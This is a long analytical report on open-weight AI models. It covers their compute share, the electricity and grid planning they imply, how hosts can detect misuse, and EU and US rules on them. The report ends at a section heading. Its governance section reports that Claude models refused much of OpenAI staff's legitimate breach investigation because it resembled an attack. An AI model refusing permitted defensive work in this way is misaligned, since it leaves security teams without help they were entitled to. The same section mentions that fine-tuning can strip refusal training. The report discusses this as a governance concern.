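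Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and in May 2026 Epoch AI expected their share to grow quickly. OpenAI's capacity had been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If the two companies started with 20 percent and both grew at OpenAI's rate while the world's rate held, they would have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five.

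Everyone else could have more computing even if their share fell. In the first two and a half years of that example, their share falls from 80 to 60 percent, but world capacity grows almost sixteenfold, so the amount left for them grows about twelvefold. Open-weight models could therefore use much more computing than they do at the start.

The outcome would be very different if world capacity grew more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year and doubts that it can keep rising at recent rates unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth. If world capacity only doubled each year while Anthropic and OpenAI still quadrupled theirs, the two companies would have 80 percent of the total after two years, and everyone else would have the same amount of computing as at the start. Providers of open-weight models would have to outbid other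 users for chips or serve more tokens with the chips they had. Long contracts would protect some providers for a while, though a large developer can pay an owner to give up capacity, as Anthropic did when it rented a whole data center from xAI.

Epoch AI based its forecast on Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue, especially Anthropic's, which had more than tripled in annual terms in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI thought that pace was almost certainly unsustainable. Most of the move to open-weight models on Vercel's gateway came after the forecast. If customers keep moving, the two companies will have less money for new capacity unless investors make up the difference. But open-weight models would not use all the computing the companies give up, because a model like DeepSeek V4.1 Flash may need only a small part of it to do the same work.

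## Forecasts and the planning of data centers and power supply

A few percent of the world's AI computing is a small load by the standards of the electricity industry. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of power for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. If 3 percent of the 28 million H100-equivalents that may have existed in mid-2026 ran open-weight models, they would draw about 0.9 gigawatts at that rate. Over a year at full power, they would use about 8 terawatt-hours (8 billion kilowatt-hours), while all data centers together used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. The forecasts that utilities rely on differ from one another by far more than 8 terawatt-hours.

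### How the main forecasts are built

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, forecasts data centers' electricity use from the number of servers that manufacturers have shipped and the number that industry analysts expect them to ship over the next five years. In the agency's April special report, *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, Spencer and Singh (2026) expect shipments of AI chips to rise 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030. Data centers would then use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 3 percent of the world's electricity, and those built mainly for AI would account for nearly half of data centers' use.

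Besides this central case, the report has one with faster adoption of AI, one with slower adoption, and a High Efficiency case in which companies choose smaller models that suit the job and move some work to personal devices. Open-weight models make both changes easier, so the High Efficiency case comes closest to describing their effect. But it assumes the same demand for AI services as the central case, so it includes no rebound in use. Elsewhere, Spencer and Singh name the Jevons paradox as a reason why efficiency leads people to use more AI.

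Spencer and Singh used open-weight models in the report to estimate electricity use per task, because anyone can run these models on a metered server. The chips used about 0.05 watt-hours for a simple text answer from a model with 70 billion weights, and an estimated 50 watt-hours when the same model used reasoning to work through a task as an agent. The agency also uses OpenRouter's traffic to show how fast AI use is growing, as in the slides by Kauf (2026), *Key questions on energy and AI*. But this traffic is a poor guide to electricity use. OpenRouter's tokens grew 25-fold in the year to November 2026, while electricity use at AI-focused data centers grew by 50 percent in 2025.

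Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory uses a similar method for the United States. Its *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the number of installed servers by the average power each one draws, then adds storage, networking and cooling. It estimates that data centers will use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 11.8 percent of US electricity, up from 192 terawatt-hours, or 4.7 percent, in 2024. The full range is 521 to 843 terawatt-hours.

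In its central estimate, the laboratory assumes that AI servers used for inference run at 20 percent of their computing capability in 2030 and draw 20 percent of their rated power when idle. Raising both figures to 30 percent adds 133 terawatt-hours without adding any servers. Smith and colleagues point out that the need for grid capacity would not change, because the same buildings would use more of the power they had already reserved. An open-weight release that fills idle chips would also raise electricity use in this way, although part of the 133 terawatt-hours comes from the higher idle power.

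The laboratory does not model price responses, and it leaves out large shifts in market conditions, which it considers too speculative to quantify. Its chip data are also uncertain. Between editions, the market-research firm IDC cut its forecast of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half but raised its revenue forecast, because manufacturers are selling fewer but more powerful and more expensive chips. In early 2025, the IEA forecast that US data centers would use about 430 terawatt-hours in 2030, compared with the laboratory's 649. The difference is more than all US data centers used in 2024, even though both forecasts are based on shipments.

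EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electricity companies, has also raised its 2030 range, which is 60 percent higher in *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) than in its earlier scenarios. Smith and colleagues put the new range at roughly 390 to 800 terawatt-hours.

Epoch AI forecasts computing capacity from chip sales, companies' disclosed power capacity, and spending. The largest cloud companies have been raising their investment by about 70 percent a year, and a dollar buys about 30 percent more computing each year, so computing capacity should grow two- to threefold annually. OpenAI itself forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI's method accounts for better chips but not for models that need less computing per task.

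Grid operators start their forecasts from connection requests. A developer that wants to connect a large new load applies to the operator or the local utility, which studies whether the grid can carry it. The resulting queue lists each project's megawatts and location, but the operator has to guess how many projects will go ahead. The IEA has begun to check construction directly and now follows 93 large AI data centers by satellite, according to 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026), a Chinese summary of the agency's November outlook. The capacity of these centers had grown tenfold in two years.

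None of these methods has a separate variable for open-weight models, but shipment forecasts capture some of their effect. If providers buy more chips because Kimi K3 sells well, their orders raise the figures in the next edition of the forecast, though readers cannot tell why. Smith and colleagues note that orders extend only six months to two years ahead. Beyond that, analysts extrapolate, and a change in demand for computing could make their figures far too high or too low.

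### From a release to a grid connection

Seven providers were able to sell access to Kimi K3 on the day Moonshot published its weights because they already had chips running. Adding capacity takes much longer, as the estimates by Spencer and Singh and by Epoch AI show.

| Step | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Offering a new open-weight model on chips already running | Hours to days |
| Installing delivered chips | A few weeks to three months |
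| Bringing a new memory-chip factory into operation | Two years |
| Obtaining a large transformer | Two to three years |
| Obtaining a gas turbine | About five years |
| Connecting to the grid, in many places | Five to ten years |

A developer that applied for a connection today and waited five years would receive power at the end of 2031. Most of OpenRouter's tokens now go to models less than three months old. If that pace continued, the models in use would turn over about 20 times during the wait. Developers therefore cannot plan a substation around the computing needs of current models such as Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

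Shortages make the next year or two easier to forecast. AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, and Spencer and Singh cite analysts who think memory factories can support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027. Until that limit eases, a popular open-weight model mostly affects who gets the chips and how heavily they are used. The agency's fast-growth case therefore stays close to its central case in the near term, and the two diverge more after 2030. Grid connections requested now will also start to open then, so planners have to make commitments for the years when the forecasts are least reliable.

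### How open-weight models could change the load

A closed developer can concentrate its computing at a few very large campuses. Dozens of companies host the leading open-weight models, and many more run smaller models themselves, so the same computing may be spread over more sites. A private cluster of 32 H100s, enough to run Kimi K3, draws about 48 kilowatts with cooling. Its owner could probably install it in an existing commercial building without a large-load application. A thousand such clusters would need 48 megawatts, but a utility would see only growth in ordinary business use.

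Private servers also need more equipment and electricity for the same work. If a server draws 20 percent of its rated power when idle and its power rises linearly with utilization, it draws 36 percent of its rated power when 20 percent utilized and 24 percent when 5 percent utilized. A company that moves work from shared servers at 20 percent utilization to private ones at 5 percent would then need four times as many servers and about 2.7 times as much electricity. Cooling can widen the difference. According to Spencer and Singh, the best large data centers use 10 to 20 percent more electricity than their computers alone, while older or company-run sites use 50 to 70 percent more. At the middle of each range, the private servers would need about 3.7 times as much electricity as the shared ones. Nobody knows how much open-weight computing runs on private servers, so this multiplier cannot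 be applied to a whole region.

Inference might also move closer to users, but the shift will probably be modest. At 111 tokens per second, Kimi K3 takes nine seconds to write a 1,000-token answer, and sending the request across a continent and back adds less than a tenth of a second. Voice assistants and robots would benefit more from a nearby server. Large AI sites in the United States are also already fairly close to cities. Kauf reports that 19 of the 21 under construction are within 65 kilometers of a city with at least 100,000 people.

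Older chips may stay in service longer because small open-weight models run well on them, as rental prices for Nvidia's A100 suggest. Smith and colleagues assume that chips last five years, and cutting this to four lowers their projection of US electricity use in 2030 by 9 percent. Longer lifetimes would raise it if owners kept old chips in addition to buying new ones. At a site that has used up its power supply, an A100 uses electricity that a newer chip could turn into more computing, so the owner has a strong reason to replace it. Old chips are more likely to stay in use in buildings with spare power.

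Computing work that moves from data centers to laptops and phones draws its electricity through household and office connections, at a few tens of watts per device. Power plants still have to supply that electricity, but the substations beside data centers do not.

### Idle data centers and speculative requests

China's experience shows how quickly new data centers can become unneeded. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that many of the AI data centers built there in the previous two years stood unused, and cited Chinese media estimates that up to 80 percent of the new computing capacity was idle. Local governments and inexperienced investors had built quickly, expecting a boom in training. Many sites were in remote provinces with cheap electricity, which suited training better than services that must respond quickly to users. After DeepSeek's releases, more companies chose to use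 existing models rather than train their own.

Open-weight models were only part of the cause, since poor planning and badly chosen sites would have been a problem anyway. In the same months, Chinese technology companies were ordering Nvidia's H20 chips for inference, partly to run DeepSeek's models. China therefore had a surplus of one kind of capacity and a shortage of another, which a national total would not have shown. Spencer and Singh report that senior officials, including the president, have since warned against overinvestment and that developers have canceled many projects.

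Investors elsewhere have also become more cautious. Spencer and Singh tracked Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out AI computing. The companies' combined market value rose by 110 percent between March and October 2025 but had lost almost all of that gain by February 2026. AI companies also borrowed about $200 billion in 2025, so lenders now share the risk that data centers will stand empty. Nvidia has taken on some of that risk too, through its guarantee for OpenAI's planned campus in Ohio. Rents and occupancy were rising in 2026, however, and none of this shows that data centers in these companies' networks are idle.

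An electricity company, by contrast, risks building for customers who never arrive. In Texas, requests to connect large loads rose from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to more than 230 gigawatts in January 2026. The record demand on the state's main grid is 85 gigawatts. About three quarters of the earlier requests were for data centers. If that share has held, the data centers in the queue would need about 170 gigawatts. At OpenAI's ratio, that would be enough for nearly ten times the AI computing running worldwide at the end of 2025. S&P Global (2026) expects data centers in Texas to draw 13.5 gigawatts from the grid in 2026.

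Other countries have similar queues. IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* puts 140 proposed schemes in the United Kingdom at 50 gigawatts, 5 gigawatts more than the country's peak demand. A developer that needs one site can apply in several places and keep whichever connection comes first. Even for real projects, operators often request oversized connections at the start and fill their buildings gradually, as IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* explains. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers use only about half of their connection capacity on average, partly because they need backup. At that rate, the average demand of 74 gigawatts in their central forecast for 2030 would require 148 gigawatts of connections.

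Utilities and regulators have responded by making it more expensive to reserve power and not use it. Many now ask for larger advance payments and proof that a project is ready, and some give ready projects priority for connection. From January 2027, Virginia will have a separate rate class for customers that need more than 25 megawatts and have an average load above 75 percent of their peak. These customers will have to make a long-term commitment, pay a minimum charge regardless of use, and pay a fee if they leave early. Hydro-Québec has proposed charging data centers above 5 megawatts about twice what large customers pay now.

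The thresholds matter if open-weight models spread computing over smaller sites. At 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, Virginia's 25-megawatt threshold corresponds to about 23,000 H100-equivalents, and Hydro-Québec's 5-megawatt threshold to about 4,500. Several providers with 15-megawatt sites would fall outside the Virginia class but together add as much load to the region as one large customer inside it. A large site whose traffic falls sharply at night might also fall outside the class. Large advance payments also favor companies like Google over small inference providers, though most small providers rent space in buildings that someone else has connected to the grid.

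### A planning example: 110 megawatts

Suppose a region's data centers have 100,000 H100-equivalents, all running closed models, and a developer applies to connect another 100,000 for open-weight models. OpenAI's ratio gives about 110 megawatts for each 100,000.

The power needed per unit of computing is falling. Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI had about 2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2023 and 1.5 a year later. If its computing grows fourfold in 2026 while its power grows 2.5- to 3-fold, as outside forecasts suggest, the ratio will drop to between 0.7 and 0.85. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would then need 70 to 85 megawatts. A developer with a 110-megawatt connection would probably use the spare power for more chips, so the size of the connection predicts the site's eventual load better than today's computing needs do.

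The table compares three outcomes at the 2025 ratio and leaves out general growth in AI. With strong expansion, all the open-weight use is new. With diversion, half of the closed models' work moves to open-weight models and no new work is added. In the last case, a fifth of the original work moves to personal devices. These proportions are illustrative.

| Outcome | H100-equivalents needed | Power needed | Left unused if the region builds for 220 MW |
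|---|---|---|---|
| Strong expansion | 200,000 | 220 MW | None |
| Diversion, equal computing per task | 100,000 | 110 MW | 110 MW |
| Diversion, open-weight models need a third as much | 67,000 | 73 MW | 147 MW |
| Shift to personal devices | 80,000 | 88 MW | 132 MW |

The older data centers might stay busy despite diversion. A closed developer that is short of chips would use the freed ones for training or for other customers, and the load would stay at 110 megawatts or rise again. Diversion can also add load in one region while removing it from another. If the closed models had been running in a different state, moving half of their work here would require up to 55 megawatts of new local capacity, even though worldwide demand for computing had not grown.

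Building everything at once works well only if expansion is strong or general growth fills the space. At Spencer and Singh's figure of $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt for the most advanced sites, 110 megawatts would cost $4.4 billion to $5.5 billion, most of it for computing equipment. Refusing the application avoids that cost, but if demand expands, the region may have to wait five to ten years for a connection. The developer can reduce both risks by securing land, completing the grid studies and reserving transformers early, and ordering chips only when customers appear, since chips are the most expensive part and among the quickest to install.

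The utility can divide the 110 megawatts into two stages of 55 and release the second only when the first is in use. It can also charge for reserved power. If the minimum charge were 80 percent, for example, a developer that reserved all 110 megawatts and used none would still pay for 88. The charge moves much of the loss from other electricity customers to the developer, though it doesn't improve the forecast.

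A connection that the utility may interrupt during peak demand is useful in all three cases. Spencer and Singh report that if data centers could reduce their demand for 0.1 to 1 percent of the year, or about 9 to 88 hours, existing power systems would have room for all the new data centers expected through 2035. Open-weight providers may find reducing demand easier than many businesses do, because a routing platform can send a request to another provider with the same weights in a different region. But the owner of a shared building often does not know what its tenants are running, and leaving expensive chips idle for an hour costs far more than the electricity saved.

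Building for more than one kind of tenant also makes sense in every case. Cooling is hard to change after construction, and a remote site designed for training can be difficult to reuse, as some Chinese owners discovered. A building with good network links that can cool several generations of chips can serve a closed developer, an open-weight provider or a company whose work doesn't involve language models.

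A dedicated gas plant is much harder to justify before the outcome is clear. Spencer and Singh calculate that a data center with its own gas supply needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than its demand, to cover breakdowns and sudden changes in load. A 110-megawatt data center would therefore need 143 to 187 megawatts of generators, and the turbines may take five years to arrive. The investment makes sense if expansion is strong. Under diversion or a shift to personal devices, the owner would need to find another customer for the power, and could not easily supply one without a grid connection.

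## What control over computing can do once weights are public

A company that runs a closed model can suspend a customer, correct the model or withdraw it. Once it publishes the weights, it loses those powers over every downloaded copy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a July 2026 company statement that it is very difficult to put guardrails on open-weight models or monitor their use, and that nobody can withdraw them after release. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but others can undo that training by fine-tuning the weights. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that filters a host runs outside the model can survive such fine-tuning.

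The programmer who blogs as antirez thinks leaks from closed laboratories are a greater danger than the publication of open-weight models. A model is only a few terabytes of data, and one person with access could copy it before the laboratory has finished testing it. Developers publish open-weight models after testing, when similar closed models have already been on sale for some time. Publication can still do harm, because the developer of a closed model can cut off a customer who abuses it, but no one can do that once the weights are public. Anyone who wants to use leaked or published weights needs chips.

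### What a host can see and stop

A model as large as Kimi K3 needs at least a full server of recent chips, so most of its users go through an inference provider or a cloud company. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four jobs for companies that supply computing: protecting models from theft, recording who uses how much computing, verifying customers' identities and activities, and refusing service to those who break the rules. Banks and airlines already do similar work for governments when they check customers and passengers.

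How much a company can check depends on what it sells.

| Where the model runs | Who can check the user | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| Inference provider | The provider | Account, payment, token counts and the text of requests |
| Rented chips | The cloud company | Account, payment, chips used, and probably whether they are training or running a model |
| Purchased server | The seller, at the time of sale | The purchase |
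| Personal computer | Usually nobody | Nothing about how the model is used |

Heim and colleagues wrote mainly about companies that rent out chips and customers building or deploying the most advanced AI. Inference providers can see more than chip-rental companies can, and many of the tools they would need exist. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the running of models, and found the underlying technology for 15 of them in commercial use. These include tracing requests to an account, limiting how fast a customer can send them, filtering answers and shutting down a deployment.

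However, the evidence comes from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and a small provider that hosts open-weight models may have none of these tools. Ansari also found the tools much weaker against determined opponents. Identity checks and request tracing were adequate in only two of the six situations where they applied, and none of the 20 methods was adequate against a government with advanced capabilities that runs the model itself.

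Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, suggest combining weak signals of misuse. If an automated filter flags a customer's request as possibly dangerous just as the customer's computing use jumps, the host could inspect a few specific logs, unless the activity fits the known business of a verified customer. A security company that looks for flaws in its clients' software, for example, would trigger both signals for a legitimate reason. Goemans and colleagues doubt that misuse will always need enough computing to stand out, and they say nobody has studied in depth whether the method is feasible.

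### When each request needs more computing

Hosts matter more if models need more computing to give their best answers. A developer can improve a model with more training, which it pays for once. It can also have the finished model use more computing on each request, which whoever runs the model pays for every time. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites estimates that ten times as much computing per request can improve results as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training, the main stage of training. Near the middle of that range, 100 times as much computing per request is worth about 25 times as much pre-training. The gains often level off after a few tenfold increases.

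If a future open-weight model needed 100 times as much computing per request as Kimi K3, Lambda's 16-chip cluster would complete about five requests an hour instead of 520. The cluster's owner could hardly use the model, even if it were very capable. Ord concludes that open-weight models would then be somewhat less useful and, in general, somewhat less dangerous.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes how long such costs last, estimating that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in cost would disappear in two to three years. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27 percent on a difficult mathematics test. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. The true fall may be slower, because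 small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on tests than in other work.

A rise in average computing per request can also be misleading. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, points out that some of the increase comes from models taking on larger tasks. An agent that works on a program for hours uses a lot of computing, but a short question may use no more than before. The average is therefore a poor guide to how much computing a short dangerous request needs.

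Extra computing can also help open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. If a dangerous ability appears first in a closed model, longer reasoning may let people get it from an open-weight model sooner, though at a higher cost per use. That cost matters much more to someone who needs thousands of answers than to someone who needs only one.

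### One harmful task or a million

An earlier version of Ord's paper gives a formula that shows why. Let N be the number of parameters in a model, D the number of tokens in its training data, d the number of answers it gives and I the number of tokens per answer. Leaving out constant factors and later stages of training, total computing is

C ≈ N × D + d × N × I

The first term is the computing used to train the model, and the second is the computing used to run it. Someone who downloads the weights needs only the second, and so avoids a share D / (D + d × I) of the total. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) uses 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer as rough values. The table adds a case in which each answer takes 100 times as many tokens.

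| Number of answers | Computing avoided at 1,000 tokens per answer | Computing avoided at 100,000 tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 99.99% | 99% |
| 10 billion | 50% | 1% |

Longer answers make free weights much less valuable to very large users but hardly change their value to small ones. Ord recognizes this exception in the October version. If someone wants good results on only a few tasks, such as finding information needed for a chemical or biological weapon, heavy use of computing makes more models good enough. Publishing weights could then become more dangerous even as it became less important commercially.

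Suppose a harmful task using Kimi K3 takes 100 agent requests of average length on OpenRouter, or about 8.6 million tokens. At the highest throughput that SemiAnalysis measured for coding agents, a server with eight B300s could process that many in a little over two minutes. A million such tasks in a week would take about 1,800 B300s. A cloud company can easily notice a new customer who wants 1,800 chips, but two minutes of work on one server would not stand out from ordinary traffic. To catch a single task, a host has to recognize harmful content in the requests, which a company that only rents out chips normally cannot read.

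### Ways around the hosts

If one provider turns a customer away, the customer can try another. Ornn reports that OpenRouter listed 18 to 22 providers for several popular open-weight models in September 2026. Spread evenly over 20 providers, the million-task operation would use about 90 chips at each and look like an ordinary business. Providers could share warnings about suspicious customers, much as Heim and colleagues suggest for spotting a large training run split among several clouds. A routing platform would see all the traffic passing through it, and a cloud company may supply chips to several providers at once.

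Checks in one country may send customers to another, so Heim and colleagues consider international adoption essential. Even a country with a small share of the world's chips could undermine an agreement. China has 4 to 8 percent of them, or at least a million H100-equivalents, far more than the million-task operation needs. An agreement without China could still make abuse slower and more expensive for people who cannot get service in China, but it would do little against a government with its own chips.

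Running the model privately is harder to detect. A customer could rent a cluster like Hyperstack's, with 32 H100s, for about $1,500 a day. The cloud company would see the account and the load but not the requests. A US reporting rule, since revoked, covered clusters about 3,000 times as powerful. A threshold low enough to include a cluster that small would also cover many universities and ordinary companies, such as a law firm that rents chips to keep its contracts private. The cloud company could still verify who is renting, which would help investigators after an incident. If the user buys the chips, only the seller has a record.

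Smaller models further weaken control over computing because they eventually run on hardware people already own. Using data up to August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models overall with open-weight models that fit on a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500. The small models trailed by six to seven and a half months on three measures and by about a year on a ranking based on users' votes. The lag in practical use may be longer because developers often tune small models to particular tests.

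Epoch AI also assumed short conversations of about 8,000 tokens, which left room on the card for about 40 billion weights. At 20,000 tokens, by its figures, the card has room for only about 25 billion. At the same rate, the working memory alone for an average agent request on OpenRouter would take more than twice the card's capacity. Designs that use less memory per token will ease this constraint, but for now a gaming card is a much better substitute for a data center on short tasks than on long ones.

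Epoch AI found that the largest open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four months. If small models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months, hosts have a special position for about two to eight months after an ability first appears in a large open-weight model. This is only a rough guide because the two lags come from different tests and years. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) expects a longer wait, with a single gaming card matching the large open-weight model GLM 5.2 in about 18 months.

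A delay is useful if defenders can use the time. Software companies can find and repair many flaws in a few months, but biological defenses take longer. Amodei argues that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defenses would take years to build even in the best case, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. Other points of control, such as the companies that make DNA to order, matter more in biology. Goemans and colleagues note that the US government's AI plan requires federally funded researchers to use suppliers that screen their orders. Such screening works whichever model a customer used.

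### The costs of watching customers

Reading customers' requests is the best way to detect a single harmful one, but it is also the most intrusive. Ansari argues that monitoring each request raises sharper privacy problems than monitoring training runs, because it exposes what people ask. Many customers have good reasons to object, and some already choose providers that keep no copy of their data. These customers include researchers who want to keep their test questions for AI models secret, according to *How far behind are open models?*.

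A provider that keeps no logs can still filter requests as they arrive, but it has nothing to inspect if it becomes suspicious later. Heim and colleagues would avoid much of this problem by relying on information that cloud companies already hold, such as bills and hardware use. They also hope that confidential computing, which uses protected hardware to hide data from the host, will let customers prove facts about their work without revealing the rest. Checking bills and hardware use is more private than logging requests, but for now it is mainly useful against large operations.

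Customers abroad may also fear that a foreign government will access the records. Heim and colleagues mention that the US government ordered Microsoft to hand over data from more than 42,000 accounts in 2022, and that Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services. Such fears could drive customers to hosts in countries without monitoring.

Checks also cost money, and a small provider has fewer customers to spread the expense over. Heim and colleagues expected their plan to do little harm to competition because it covered only very large workloads. That reason would not apply if every host of an open-weight model had to screen its customers. A government could require basic identity checks from all hosts and reserve closer monitoring for heavy users or the most capable models. This would leave small hosts with less to do, but someone with a single harmful task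 would also face fewer checks.

### Who benefits when computing is scarce

In July 2026, 235 companies signed an open letter in favor of open-weight models, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Microsoft (2026), which organized the letter, argues that relying on a few closed models weakens competition and creates single points of failure. Outsiders can examine open-weight models for faults, and defenders can use them against attackers who have advanced AI. *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (Axios, 2026) notes that companies that sell chips or computing, such as the signatories Nvidia and Amazon, gain from every additional model. Anthropic has the opposite interest because it sells closed models.

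After OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's staff first tried to investigate with Anthropic's Claude models, which refused much of the work because it resembled an attack. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* uses the case to argue that guardrails can obstruct defenders as well as attackers. A closed developer could solve part of this problem by giving verified security teams fewer restrictions, but those teams would need its approval before an emergency.

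Competition among providers benefits the most people, since a customer with no chips can still buy cheap tokens. Inspecting a model takes more resources. A week on Hyperstack's cluster costs about $10,750, which a funded laboratory can afford more easily than a student can, though either could study a small model on a gaming card.

Full privacy is expensive for anyone who wants a large model. To process 100 contracts a month, the law firm would pay about $47,000 to keep a rented cluster running, compared with about $3 for Moonshot's service. The firm could instead rent the cluster for a few hours and process the contracts in one batch, or accept a weaker model on its own computer. The choice is much easier for a large bank with enough work to keep a cluster busy.

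Governments want independence as well as privacy. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that they need models that no vendor can withdraw and that they can adapt with secret data on isolated systems. Published weights meet that need only for a government with enough chips. A government that rents computing abroad depends on a foreign cloud company instead of a foreign developer. Even if it buys its own chips, it will need replacements within several years, and another country may block their export.

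Heavier use of reasoning would widen the differences between users, because those who can afford far more computing per request can get much better results from the same weights. Public clusters could narrow this gap for universities and small companies. Their operators could also check who uses them, so access to computing could widen without weakening control over it.

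## Laws and policies on open-weight models and the capacity that runs them

AI laws mostly place duties on the developers that train and release models, while energy and export rules apply to data centers and chips. A company that runs someone else's published weights has few duties under any of these rules.

### The European Union's partial exemption

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Fines can reach 3 percent of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

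A developer doesn't have to keep the technical documentation or inform companies that build on its model if it releases the model under a free and open-source license and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it. The developer must still have a copyright policy and provide the data summary.

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model qualifies only if its weights are published under a license that lets anyone use, modify and distribute it without payment. A license that requires separate commercial agreements for some uses does not meet this requirement. Moonshot's license for Kimi K3 requires such an agreement from larger companies that sell access to the model, so K3 probably does not qualify. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT License, which requires no such agreement.

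The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model for serious risks, reduce them, report incidents and secure the model against theft. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so a model with K3.1 Pro's 104 billion active parameters reaches the threshold at about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot reported training an earlier model, Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens, so K3.1 Pro is probably above the threshold. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the most heavily used open-weight model on OpenRouter, is probably below it. With at most 16 billion active parameters, it would need more than 100 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, far more than developers usually report.

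The count covers only computing that improves a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. Computing done after release does not count toward the threshold. In the last full week of November, OpenRouter's customers ran 113.5 trillion tokens on V4.1 Flash. At that rate, running the model would take 10²⁵ operations in less than six weeks if every input token were new, or in about a year with most input cached. These figures cover only one platform.

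The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include its reach. The Act presumes high reach when a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Anthropic could count its customers, but DeepSeek cannot do the same for the people who use its published weights. Each of the 50 providers that serve V4.1 Flash through OpenRouter knows only its own users.

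A company that modifies a model can become the provider of a new one. The guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computing used to train the original, and the new provider's duties cover only the modification. If the original took 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. If the law firm from the earlier examples fine-tuned K3.1 Pro on 10,000 contracts with their summaries, it would use about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations, and that threshold is nearly 50,000 times higher. Almost all of the fine-tuned models on Hugging Face must fall far below their own thresholds, even if thousands of them together use a great deal of computing.

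Qualifying open models below 10²⁵ operations are exempt from the technical documentation, which includes energy use. Other developers must record their model's known or estimated energy consumption, which they may calculate from the computing used. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act calls for the energy used in training but, for inference, only the computing needed for a benchmark task, because the electricity used depends on the hardware. Developers give this information to the authorities on request and need not publish it. A benchmark figure would help a planner estimate the load per token, but the planner would still need to know how many tokens people run and where.

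The AI Office can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but for an open-weight model such an order can only stop further distribution.

EU governments approved a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). It postpones the rules for some high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. It also simplifies duties for smaller organizations and bans additional harmful uses, such as intimate deepfakes made without consent, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. Neither Xinhua nor ALFIE lists a change to the exemption for open models or to the 10²⁵ threshold. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen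 Problem* (2026), though she objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems.

### American support for open models

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 includes a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI, which leaves the decision to publish weights to developers but tells agencies to create a supportive environment. Most of the section's recommendations are about access to computing. Universities and start-ups often cannot afford the long contracts that cloud companies require, so the plan calls for spot and forward markets in computing, like those for commodities. It also supports the National AI Research Resource, a pilot program that gives researchers access to computers, models and data, much of it donated by companies.

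The plan therefore reflects the fact that open weights are of little use without chips, but it sets no target for how much capacity open models should have. A better market would make idle chips easier to rent, which could help a university that needs a cluster for a week. It would not lower the price much in a year like 2026, when nearly all the chips were already rented.

US export rules have mostly exempted published weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that required licenses to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Published weights were exempt, and so were closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, so each release of a stronger open-weight model would have exempted more closed ones. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

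California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A model of K3.1 Pro's size would have to be trained on about 160 trillion tokens to reach it. Like the EU threshold, California's counts the operations used for training and for a developer's later modifications, but not those used to run the model.

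### The House report on Chinese models

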